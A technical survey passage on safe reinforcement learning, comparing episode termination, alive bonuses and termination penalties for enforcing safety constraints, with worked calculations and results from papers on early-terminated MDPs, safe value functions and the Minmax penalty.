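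The reward or penalty on the final step also matters in very different tasks. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check images it has generated and either repair them or declare them finished. At first, the model received a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a wrong image finished and no bonus for declaring a correct one finished. A revised reward added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one. This lowered the confidence in the image's correctness at which stopping broke even from 100% to 50%. The model began to stop too early, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong images that it had declared finished. The comparison uses a single seed, so the three-point drop is uncertain, but the mechanism is the same as for the robot that is penalized for staying upright.

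### Alive bonuses

The usual remedy in walking tasks is an alive bonus, a constant reward for each step the robot stays upright. Suppose a robot that can't yet walk gets a penalty of 0.3 per step for effort and no other reward. Staying upright is then worth −30, so the robot does better to fall and end the episode. With a bonus of 1 per step, staying upright is worth +70, which the robot would lose by falling.

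*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, still uses a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

A bonus that is too large makes standing still the best policy. Suppose walking earns 1 per step on top of the bonus $b$ but carries a 1-in-200 chance of a fall on each step, while standing earns only $b$ and is perfectly safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two policies are worth

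$$V_{\text{walk}} = \frac{1+b}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.995} \approx 67(1+b), \qquad V_{\text{stand}} = \frac{b}{1-0.99} = 100b$$

With a bonus of 1, walking is worth about 134 and standing 100. With a bonus of 5, walking is worth about 401 and standing 500. The chance of falling is the same in both cases, but with the larger bonus, the expected loss from falling exceeds the extra reward for walking.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They used TD3, a standard algorithm that reuses old experience, and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. With no bonus, the robot fell forward and did not learn a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

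The problem was worse when the policy set target joint angles instead of forces, because the robot could then stand still by holding one constant set of angles, which was easy to learn and earned the alive bonus on every step. Reda and colleagues had to start the robot from more varied positions before it learned to walk. An alive bonus therefore affects whether a fall is worth avoiding and how much risk is worth taking, and a designer who sets it only to speed up learning may change both.

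### Time limits mistaken for terminations

A learner that treats a time limit as a termination punishes the agent in the same way, even though no violation has occurred. This error mainly affects agents that behave safely, because an agent that falls over early never reaches the limit.

If the agent can't observe the time, the same healthy state has a target of 100 on most visits and 1 when the time limit ends the episode, so the value estimate settles in between. A limit of 200 steps has roughly the effect of a 1-in-200 chance of termination on every step, which would lower the value of a robot earning 1 per step from 100 to about 67. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* reports that PPO often learned well at first, then levelled off as agents became good enough to reach the limit more often.

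The correction keeps $\gamma V(s')$ in the target when time runs out. With it, an agent trained only on 200-step episodes of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Reda and colleagues found significant gains from the same correction with TD3, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the time limit more readily. These results are old, and newer software such as OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, distinguishes time limits from terminations, as Gymnasium does.

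Some tasks end at a fixed time. In these tasks, the state should include the remaining time, and nothing that happens after the limit counts. An agent can therefore learn to be less cautious near the end. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a Hopper agent that could observe the remaining time in a 300-step task learned to throw itself forward just before the end, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

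In another of its tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from an exit. At each step, the car can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so the only punishment for a collision is losing the chance to reach the exit.

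Suppose the car is one place away, and a failed overtaking attempt that doesn't cause a collision leaves it where it was. With two steps left, staying in the queue and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$. Overtaking at once succeeds with probability $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, so it is better to wait. With one step left, waiting succeeds half the time and overtaking 80% of the time, so the best policy is to overtake. Overtaking is just as likely to cause a collision as before, but the agent has almost no future reward left to lose. If the harm from a collision does not also shrink as the episode nears its end, the designer needs a separate penalty for it.

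### The early-terminated MDP

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, asked when termination can replace a safety constraint altogether. They start from a constrained MDP with budget $d$ and turn it into an ordinary one. The agent's running total of cost, $b$, becomes part of the state. As long as $b$ is within the budget, the actions and rewards work as before. Once $b$ exceeds the budget, the agent moves to an absorbing state $s_e$ and receives a termination reward $r_e$:

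$$r'(s, b, a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le d \\ r_e & \text{if } b > d \end{cases}$$

The agent needs the running total of costs because the same state and action can end the episode on one visit and not on another, depending on past costs. If the budget is zero, the first cost ends the episode, so the agent doesn't need the total. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) covers a harder case where an overseer ends episodes based on accumulated costs that the agent can't observe.

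Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is also the best policy in the constrained one. The proof compares two groups of policies. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers termination, so it has the same return in both problems. A policy that exceeds the budget at step $h$ keeps the reward it has collected by then and receives $r_e$. The best achievable return in the new problem is therefore

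$$V^*_{ET} = \max\left\{ \max_{\pi \text{ within budget}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\;\; \max_{\pi \text{ over budget}} \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e\Big) \right\}$$

where $H$ is the length of a full episode. Lowering $r_e$ reduces the second term and leaves the first alone. Since an episode of limited length can only contain a limited amount of reward, some value of $r_e$ makes the second term smaller. For example, if the best policy within the budget earns 70 and another policy collects 90 before it breaks the limit, any $r_e$ below −20 is enough.

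The result holds only if at least one policy stays within the budget. It also shows why termination alone may not be enough. With $r_e = 0$, the policy that collects 90 and then breaks the limit would have the highest return, because the future reward it gives up is less than the reward it gained by ignoring the constraint.

### What changes when outcomes depend on chance

The proof assumes that the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Each policy then produces a single trajectory from a given starting state, so it either always stays within the budget or always exceeds it. If either is stochastic, a policy can stay within the budget in some episodes and exceed it in others, and the two problems are no longer equivalent.

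Ending the episode at a violation replaces a limit on average cost with a limit on the cost of every trajectory. Suppose the budget is an average cost of 25 per episode, and a delivery policy has a cost of 10 in 80% of episodes and 60 in the other 20%. Its average cost is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 20$, so it satisfies the constrained MDP. In the early-terminated MDP, however, one episode in five ends with $r_e$. If $r_e$ is very low, the agent will prefer any policy that never exceeds 25, even one that earns much less reward.

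A very low $r_e$ discourages randomised policies in the same way. The robot that did best by mixing a fast, risky gait with a slow, safe one would then always choose the slow gait.

The stricter limit may be what the designer wants. A policy that never exceeds the budget also satisfies the limit on the average, so the agent gives up reward but does not become less safe. If the budget is zero, the two limits are the same, because the average cost can be zero only if the cost is zero in practically every episode.

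However, there may be no policy that keeps every trajectory within the budget. If a robot falls in one episode in a thousand when walking and one in ten thousand when standing still, a very low $r_e$ makes it stand still, however much reward it could get by walking. The proof's meaning of "low enough" then no longer applies, and someone has to choose $r_e$ by deciding how much risk of falling to accept for more reward.

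### How much faster learning can be

Termination also saves the agent from learning about states it should never visit. Sun and colleagues measure this with regret, which is the total return an algorithm loses while learning, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. They consider tasks with $|S|$ states, of which $|S_c|$ are unsafe. Entering an unsafe state costs 1, and an agent that has entered the unsafe set can't leave it. For deterministic tasks of this kind, they show that some algorithm for the early-terminated problem has a worst-case regret lower than that of any algorithm for the constrained problem by a factor of at least

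$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

With 100 states, the ratio is $100/61 \approx 1.64$ if 40 are unsafe and $100/11 \approx 9.1$ if 90 are. If only one is unsafe, the ratio is 1, because replacing one state with a single absorbing state leaves the number of states unchanged.

The ratio of 1.64 does not guarantee that an agent learns 1.64 times faster. The two worst cases are different tasks, and the bound for the constrained problem comes from a task whose constraint is so loose that every policy satisfies it. An algorithm for the constrained problem could also detect that nothing useful happens after a violation and stop exploring there. But the practical benefit could also be larger, because the ratio excludes the steps saved by ending episodes early.

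### Limited state visitation

The drawback is that an agent whose episodes keep ending early explores only a small part of its environment. If an untrained agent has a 5% chance of a violation on each step, it reaches step 32 in about 19% of episodes and step 100 in fewer than 1%. It therefore gathers most of its experience near the start and very little further away, where the goal may be. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation. In their example, an agent moving at random among strips of lava covers much less of the map when touching lava ends the episode.

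The method of Pronovost and colleagues provides a useful test because it keeps the future value after a stop, which removes most of the other effect of termination. They tested it with both missed and false emergency stops. When the expert missed 99% of the stops it should have made, the lander still succeeded in 95% of test episodes. False stops did more harm. Success was 91% when random stops would interrupt 90% of otherwise faultless episodes, and 61% when they would interrupt 99%. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the drop to the later states that the agent never sees, but each false stop also carried a penalty of 1, which may have contributed. The method worked well except at extreme rates of interruption, though it started with a policy that already had some ability to land, unlike an agent learning from scratch.

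Early violations can also leave an agent too cautious to explore. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) shows this with a task in which the agent must cross a small island without entering the water. Penalties for early failures led to policies that avoided the water but never reached the goal.

Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network to TD3 to counter limited visitation. The network summarises the last few states, actions and rewards in a context variable, which becomes an extra input to both the policy and the value estimate. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Sun and colleagues treat different starting positions as different tasks, hoping that what the agent learns near one position will carry over to places it has rarely seen.

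In a navigation task where the current position is all the agent needs to know, remembering the past could not help directly. The recurrent network still did much better than plain TD3 when every episode started in the centre of the map, which limits the states an agent sees. This supports the idea that the network helps the agent generalise. But the network also beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 ordinary control tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, so at least some of its benefit is unrelated to constraints.

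### Which experiments isolate termination

In the main maze experiment, an agent started in the centre of a square 16 units wide and had 32 steps to reach a target at the edge without touching lava. It earned 30 for every step at the target and lost 0.1 on every other step. The termination reward was −10. The comparison included constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which makes small policy updates and estimates their effect on cost, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

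| Method | Successful runs, easy maze | Successful runs, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Termination with the recurrent network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These differences are too large to be mostly luck. If CPO and the new method were equally good, a gap as wide as 10 to 4 would occur about once in a hundred experiments. But unlike CPO, the new method ends episodes at a violation, has a recurrent network and reuses old experience, and we can't tell from the table which of these mattered. If plain TD3 ran with the same termination rule, its two successes out of ten would suggest that most of the improvement came from the network.

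The next three tasks came with positive budgets. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, from Safety Gym, a simple robot and a car try to reach goals without entering hazards, with budgets of 25 and 50 per episode. In PointGather, a robot tries to collect apples and avoid bombs, with a budget of 0.1, or one bomb every ten episodes. Sun and colleagues treated all three budgets as zero and ended the episode at the first cost, with a termination reward of −1. Their method combined high reward with low cost better than the alternatives in all three tasks.

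This result again doesn't separate the effect of termination from that of the network. The low costs may also partly reflect the rule itself, because an episode that ends at its first cost can't contain a second. Measuring the finished policy's safety would require running it for full episodes. In a more controlled comparison on the car task, one agent trained with the true budget, which it could observe along with the remaining time, and another trained with a budget of zero. The zero budget led to lower cost and, more surprisingly, higher reward. Learning to avoid every hazard may have been easier than learning when to risk one.

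A zero budget fails when the task requires some cost. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent inside a closed ring of hazards with a budget of 1, enough to cross the ring once. If the first cost ends the episode, the agent never learns what lies outside.

The clearest test of termination in the paper uses Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, three simulated robots that have to move forward without falling. Sun and colleagues trained plain TD3 and the version with the recurrent network, each with and without termination at a fall. Both learned to move only when a fall ended the episode. Each method used the same network in both conditions, so the termination rule, together with its small penalty of −1, must have made the difference. The researchers had also removed the alive bonus during training so that it would not favour either condition.

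This shows that termination helps an agent learn to walk, but not that it can enforce a constraint that conflicts with the task. A robot rewarded for speed gains little by falling. Sun and colleagues call constraints like not falling "loose" because the best policy would satisfy them even if nobody imposed them.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Reda and colleagues, whose TD3 agent needed an alive bonus to learn a gait even though a fall ended the episode. But the two experiments used different simulators and reward functions, and the penalty of −1 may have partly served the same purpose as the bonus.

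OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark of the library's methods, has a cleaner comparison for constraints that do conflict with the task. It includes PPO alone, PPO with early termination and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. In the first three tasks below, a walking robot must keep to a speed limit. In the others, a vehicle must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

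| Task | PPO alone | PPO with early termination | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 5,978 / 958 | 2,802 / 0.2 | 3,262 / 12.1 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 9,116 / 960 | 6,321 / 0.0 | 6,624 / 5.9 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 2,337 / 550 | 1,643 / 0.8 | 962 / 14.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 33.4 / 58.1 | 17.9 / 21.6 | 13.3 / 21.7 |
| CarButton1 | 17.5 / 374 | 4.5 / 25.0 | 0.3 / 55.5 |
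| PointGoal2 | 25.5 / 159 | 6.1 / 25.0 | 2.0 / 41.2 |

On these three speed-limit tasks, termination reduced the cost almost to zero, far below the 25 units allowed, without a recurrent network. On Ant and Humanoid, the agents earned somewhat less reward than those with a Lagrange multiplier. Termination gives a strong incentive here because PPO alone exceeds the speed limit on most steps in Ant and Humanoid, so it would use up the budget early in the episode and lose nearly all the reward after that. Slowing down is also a simple way to avoid the cost.

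On the benchmark's eight hazard tasks, early termination kept the cost within the limit and earned more reward than the Lagrange multiplier, but on five of them the agent probably had not learned to stay within the limit. On those five, the reported cost of PPO with early termination is exactly 25.00, with a spread of 0.00. The likely explanation is that every test episode ran until the agent had used up its budget and the rule stopped it. A robot without this stop would presumably go on to exceed the limit.

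## How large must the penalty for a fatal mistake be?

Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a goal and pays 0.5 for every step. A safe route takes 10 steps. A shortcut takes 4, but after 2 of them the robot has a 20% chance of crashing, which ends the episode with a termination penalty $P$. Without discounting, the two routes return

$$\text{safe} = 10 - 10 \times 0.5 = 5, \qquad \text{shortcut} = 0.8\,(10 - 2) + 0.2\,(-1 - P) = 6.2 - 0.2P$$

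The safe route is better if $P$ is above 6. If the reward per step is −1.5 instead, the safe route returns −5 and the shortcut returns $2.6 - 0.2P$, so $P$ has to exceed 38. The threshold rises because the time saved by the shortcut is now worth more, while the value of the goal and the probability of a crash are unchanged.

For any step cost $c$ and crash probability $q$, the safe route wins when

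$$P > \frac{6c}{q} + 2c - 10$$

The shortcut saves six steps, but the robot crashes in only a fraction $q$ of episodes, so the total loss from a crash has to exceed the saving divided by $q$. If each step has a cost of $c$, the penalty therefore has to exceed $6c/q + 2c - 10$. The 10 is the goal reward that the robot loses by crashing, and the $2c$ is the step cost it avoids because the episode ends two steps earlier. With a crash probability of 20% and a step cost of 0.3, this threshold is negative, so ending the episode is enough without an added penalty. With a crash probability of 1% and a step cost of 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 291.

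A designer rarely knows these numbers before training. The theorem on early-terminated MDPs shows that a low enough termination reward exists in deterministic tasks. In three other lines of work, researchers have tried to determine how low that reward must be.

### A penalty based on the time to failure

Thomas and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty from the range of the rewards and the delay between a mistake and the violation. In their version of the problem, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ on every step. This is worth $-C/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so it has the same effect as ending the episode with a terminal value of that size. They assume that each action has only one possible result, that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that a violation follows within $H$ steps of an irrecoverable state. The optimal policy then never takes a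 fatal action if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best future after a fatal action with the worst future after a safe one. After a fatal action, the agent can collect at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps before the violation. After a safe action, it can avoid violations forever and earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step. Multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ shows that the safe action is better when

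$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}\,C$$

which rearranges to the condition above. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it gives these thresholds:

| Steps to the violation, $H$ | Most reward before the violation | $C$ must exceed | Terminal value must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.106 | −10.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 0.653 | −65 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.73 | −173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 151 | −15,100 |

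The earlier example of a car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop corresponds to $H = 50$ if the agent acts 20 times a second. When the delay is long, discounting has the largest effect on the threshold. It shrinks a penalty that comes 500 steps after the mistake to less than 1% of its size.

The proof omits the step that takes the agent into the irrecoverable state. Correcting this means replacing $H$ with $H + 1$, which lowers the first threshold slightly, from −10.6 to −11.7.

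The formula also shows that an alive bonus, a constant added to every reward, lowers the required $C$ by the amount of the bonus. With $H = 10$, a bonus of 0.11 per step makes $C = 0$ sufficient. But if the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the terminal value has to be below about −111.

To find the optimal policy, the agent also needs to know how its actions change the world. Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, as long as the set always contains the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action still has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action it chooses is safe. The guarantee doesn't cover SMBPO, the algorithm they tested, which averages over several models because using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

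### Why a larger penalty does not change the optimum

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a single penalty $p$ for reaching a failure state. They assume that outcomes are deterministic and that failure occurs within a time $T_f$ of entering an irrecoverable state. Under these assumptions, they prove that there is a finite threshold $p^*$ above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where this is possible, and earns as much as the best safe policy.

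The proof works because the penalty affects recoverable and irrecoverable states differently. In an irrecoverable state, the agent will fail whatever it does, so the state's value falls without limit as $p$ grows. In a recoverable state, the agent can follow a safe policy and never incur the penalty, so the state's value cannot fall below that policy's return. Once $p$ is large enough, every action that leads to an irrecoverable state is worse than every action that avoids one. Raising $p$ further only changes the values of states that the optimal policy never enters.

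With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T_f = 10$, their formula gives a threshold of about 12.7. This is about 1 higher than the corrected 11.7 from Thomas and colleagues because the agent can collect one extra reward on the step when it fails.

Massiani and colleagues also solve an example exactly. A robot drives along a shelf of length $L$ at speed $v$, losing 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, then hits the ground after time $T_f$. Rewards at time $t$ count for $e^{-t/\tau}$ of their size, so a larger $\tau$ makes the agent more far-sighted. The threshold is

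$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau$$

With $L = 1$, $v = 0.2$ and $\tau = 1$, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 13.7 if it takes 2 and 295 if it takes 5. Increasing $\tau$ makes the agent more far-sighted, which lowers this threshold only up to a point. For a fall lasting 1 unit, the threshold is 59 with $\tau = 0.2$, because the agent heavily discounts the penalty, and 4.2 with $\tau = 1.5$. It rises again to 5.4 with $\tau = 10$, because the agent gives more weight to the losses from staying on the shelf.

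The required penalty also depends on the reward function used to describe the task. In another example, with $\gamma = 0.6$, a satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for being at the target orbit, any penalty above zero works, because the satellite can reach the target from every recoverable state. If it gets 1 for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111. A satellite that is moving too fast to save can still collect this reward on its way to failure, and discounting reduces a penalty of 111 ten steps away to about 0.67. A reward function that instead discourages high speed and thrust needs a penalty of 136.

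When one irrecoverable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earlier one. The penalty then comes sooner, so it can be smaller.

Some learning algorithms make a finite penalty slightly less effective. Soft actor-critic (SAC), on which SMBPO builds, also rewards the agent for varying its actions. In the optimal policy, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets how strongly variety is rewarded. A fatal action therefore always has a nonzero probability. For it to be a million times less likely than a safe action, the two values must differ by about $14\alpha$, so a higher temperature requires a larger penalty.

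Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly in this case, although a large enough one comes arbitrarily close. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state matches the constrained solution. A designer can therefore let the agent vary its actions during training and have it take only the most likely one afterwards.

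### When every option carries some risk

If even the most careful behaviour can fail, raising the penalty can change the optimal policy again. Suppose the safe route in the opening example has a 1% chance of a crash halfway, and the robot can also give up at the start for a return of 0. With a step cost of 0.5 and a crash penalty of $P$, the safe route has an expected return of $4.925 - 0.01P$. It is the best choice for penalties between about 6.7 and 492. With a smaller penalty the robot takes the shortcut, and with a larger one it gives up.

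*Safe Value Functions* leaves random outcomes for later work, but predicts that penalties will harm performance when safety cannot be guaranteed. It also shows that a penalty is a poor way to enforce a nonzero limit on risk. In one example, the agent is allowed to take a rewarding but fatal action with a probability of at most 10%. It always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%.

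In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a way to include chance. An action counts as acceptable if the agent can keep the probability of a later violation below $p$. They assume that every other action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of their conditions on the penalty is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1 - q\gamma^{H}) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^{H} - p}$$

This works only if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$, but according to the appendix, $q$ cannot exceed $p$. The denominator would then be negative, which reverses the inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty would satisfy the condition, because raising $C$ would lower the guaranteed value of an acceptable action at least as fast as the upper limit on the value of a dangerous one.

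The calculation can still work when a clear gap separates acceptable from dangerous actions. With $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.5$, $H = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the terminal value must be below about −136, compared with −10.6 in the deterministic case. If dangerous actions are fatal only 10% of the time, it must be below about −2,250.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include chance from the start. They look for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of failure, whatever the task reward is. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every episode has to end in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state, and never finishing is worse than any ending. Two properties of the environment determine the penalty:

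- The diameter, $D$, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
- The controllability, written $K$ here, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, they find the state where the probabilities of ending safely differ most. $K$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

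If task rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the Minmax penalty is

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1, an unsafe terminal state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. An absorbing state gives 0, so rewards range from −1 to 0. With $D = 2$ and $K = 1$, the formula gives −2. This is correct because the agent's total reward for reaching the goal is −2, and it would prefer the unsafe state if it lost less there.

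*ROSARL* states that any reward below $\bar{R}$ for an unsafe end makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, and that any reward above $\bar{R}$ makes every optimal policy unsafe. If both claims were true, $\bar{R}$ would be the exact threshold.

But $K$ is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then divides by zero. This happens when a robot has two safe routes to its goal, even if one is much longer. *ROSARL* gives deterministic tasks as an example of $K = 1$, but most of them have more than one safe route. The theorem applies only when $K$ is above zero, which excludes most realistic tasks.

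Part (ii) can also fail when $K$ is 1. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between a safe goal worth 0 and an unsafe end worth −1. Here $D = 1$ and $K = 1$, so $\bar{R} = -1$. If we change the reward for the unsafe end to −0.5, part (ii) implies that the agent will choose the unsafe end, but the agent still chooses the goal because 0 is more than −0.5.

The shortcut example also rules out a weaker version of part (ii), which might say only that some task reward in the allowed range would make the agent unsafe. With a step cost of 0.5, rewards range from −0.5 to 9.5, $D$ is 10 and $K$ is 0.2, so $\bar{R}$ is −500. Even with the rewards in that range that most favour the shortcut, any crash reward below about −187 makes the safe route better.

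Part (i) becomes usable if we replace $K$ with the smallest non-zero gap, $g$, between the failure probabilities of any two policies from the same state. Suppose an optimal policy fails with probability $f^*$ and a safer one with probability $f$. Let $A^*$ and $A$ be their expected rewards apart from the penalty $P$. For the first policy to be optimal, it must satisfy

$$A^* - f^*P \ge A - fP \quad\Rightarrow\quad (f^* - f)\,P \le A^* - A \le (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,D$$

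where the range of rewards has to include 0. Since $f^* - f$ is at least $g$, this is impossible if

$$P > \frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,D}{g}$$

A penalty above this level guarantees the lowest possible probability of failure. Equally safe policies no longer cause a problem, and in a deterministic task $g$ is 1. But the penalty may be much larger than necessary. For the shortcut, the formula gives 500, although 6 is enough. If two routes had crash probabilities of 1% and 0.9%, with the same diameter and rewards, the formula would give 100,000, and the agent would take the slightly safer route however much longer it took.

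The revised *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) makes more cautious theoretical claims. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that gives safe optimal policies for all task rewards, and uses diameter and controllability only to bound that penalty from above and below. The paper also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for every environment is unlikely.

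### Estimating the penalty during training

In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid calculating the diameter and controllability. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and replaces the reward for a violation with $V_{\min} - V_{\max}$, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this idea in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

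The estimate omits the division by controllability, so it can be too small when outcomes depend on chance. In the shortcut example with a step cost of 0.5, accurate values give an estimate of −10 for the crash step. This is equivalent to a penalty of 9.5, more than the 6 needed. With a step cost of 1.5, the lowest value on the safe route after the first step is −3.5 and the highest is 8.5, so the estimate is −12. This is equivalent to a penalty of 10.5, but making the safe route optimal requires more than 38, so the shortcut stays optimal.

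The estimate can also become too large. The agent keeps the most extreme values it has seen, so an early error can affect the penalty for the rest of training. The penalty can also cause its own growth. If $V_{\min}$ is −5 and $V_{\max}$ is 10, the penalty is 15, and a state where a crash is unavoidable will eventually have an estimated value of about −15. This becomes the new $V_{\min}$ and raises the penalty to 25. The growth continues as long as the agent keeps visiting such states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe a gradual increase after each accidental violation as a useful response to chance, but the rule doesn't ensure that the increases stop at the right level.

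### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a version of HalfCheetah whose head must not touch the ground. A violation ended the episode in all four tasks. The agent learned a model of the robot's movement and used it to predict 10-step continuations of situations it had already encountered. These predictions made up about 90% of the data for each update, so the agent could learn from violations that had not happened. SMBPO calculated $C$ from the formula, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and $H = 10$.

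With five seeds per method, they plotted return against the total number of violations during training. SMBPO's returns matched or exceeded those of four model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. The model may explain much of this difference, since the other methods learned only from real experience. Comparing SMBPO with MBPO, the same algorithm with $C = 0$, is a better test of the penalty. MBPO learned about as quickly but had more violations. A violation ended the episode for both agents, so the penalty made training safer than termination alone. However, the researchers chose $H = 10$ after trying only 5 and 10, and the calculated penalty may be too small if some falls become unavoidable more than 10 steps before they happen.

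*ROSARL*'s main test used a harder version of Safety Gym's PointGoal1, in which touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their estimated penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with ordinary TRPO and two constrained methods, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO, both with a cost limit of zero. Over ten seeds, the estimated penalty led to far fewer failures but a lower return. The other agents learned to collect reward quickly in short episodes that often ended in a collision.

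Ordinary TRPO is again the most useful comparison, because only the reward for a violation differed. A penalty of 1 was too small to prevent most collisions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the safer agent's lower return to a reward that encourages the robot to move towards the goal at every step, so detours earn less. Only a collision or the 1,000-step limit ends an episode, so an agent that avoids hazards also has more time to collect reward. To end with a lower return, the safer agent must have earned considerably less per step.

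The method did less well on the original PointGoal1, where the episode continues after a violation. The agent still had fewer violations than the other agents, but it struggled to earn reward. The estimated penalty is meant to be large enough for a mistake that happens once, but here the agent received it on every step inside a hazard.

### Why large penalties make learning harder

A larger penalty can be harmless for the optimal policy, which never incurs it, but an agent that is still learning sometimes will. Suppose a route passes a hazard for ten steps and the exploring agent has a 2.5% chance of a fatal random action on each step. It crashes in about 22% of attempts, even if the route is safe for a fully trained agent. Those crashes lower the average return by about 1.3 with a penalty of 6 and by about 112 with a penalty of 500. With the larger penalty, the agent has good reason to stop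 trying the route before it learns to follow it safely.

Large penalties also make values harder to estimate. If a route has a 1% chance of a crash, a penalty of 10 adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 1 to the return, and a penalty of 500 adds about 50. To estimate the average penalty per episode with a standard error of 1, the agent needs about one episode in the first case and 2,500 in the second. A neural network also has to predict values in the hundreds near a hazard and still distinguish between safe actions whose values differ by a fraction of a point. A 1% error on a penalty of 500 is as large as the safe route's whole return.

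When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand, higher values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. In *ROSARL*, a robot had to cross a small grid next to lava, with a 25% chance that a random action replaced its own. When the reward for touching lava was varied from −5 to 0, large penalties slowed learning and small ones led to unsafe policies. Averaged over 70 runs, the estimated penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. The simulated arm in Quint and colleagues' experiments also did worse under very high penalties.

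A very large penalty can be worse than none. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) describes a task in which several agents must collect data and then reach their final positions. Agents trained with PPO needed about 28 steps with no penalty for missing the final positions, 18 with a Lagrangian penalty, and about 106 with a large fixed penalty for unsuccessful attempts. These are averages over 30 runs, with unfinished runs counted as the maximum length. The failures were incomplete tasks rather than accidents, but learning from a large penalty at the end of an episode poses the same difficulty.

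In the extreme case, the penalty is so large that the task reward hardly matters. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for specific actions that software can check, removed the reward for completing the task. Success fell to zero on every seed because the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful, a failure the paper calls the "inaction trap".

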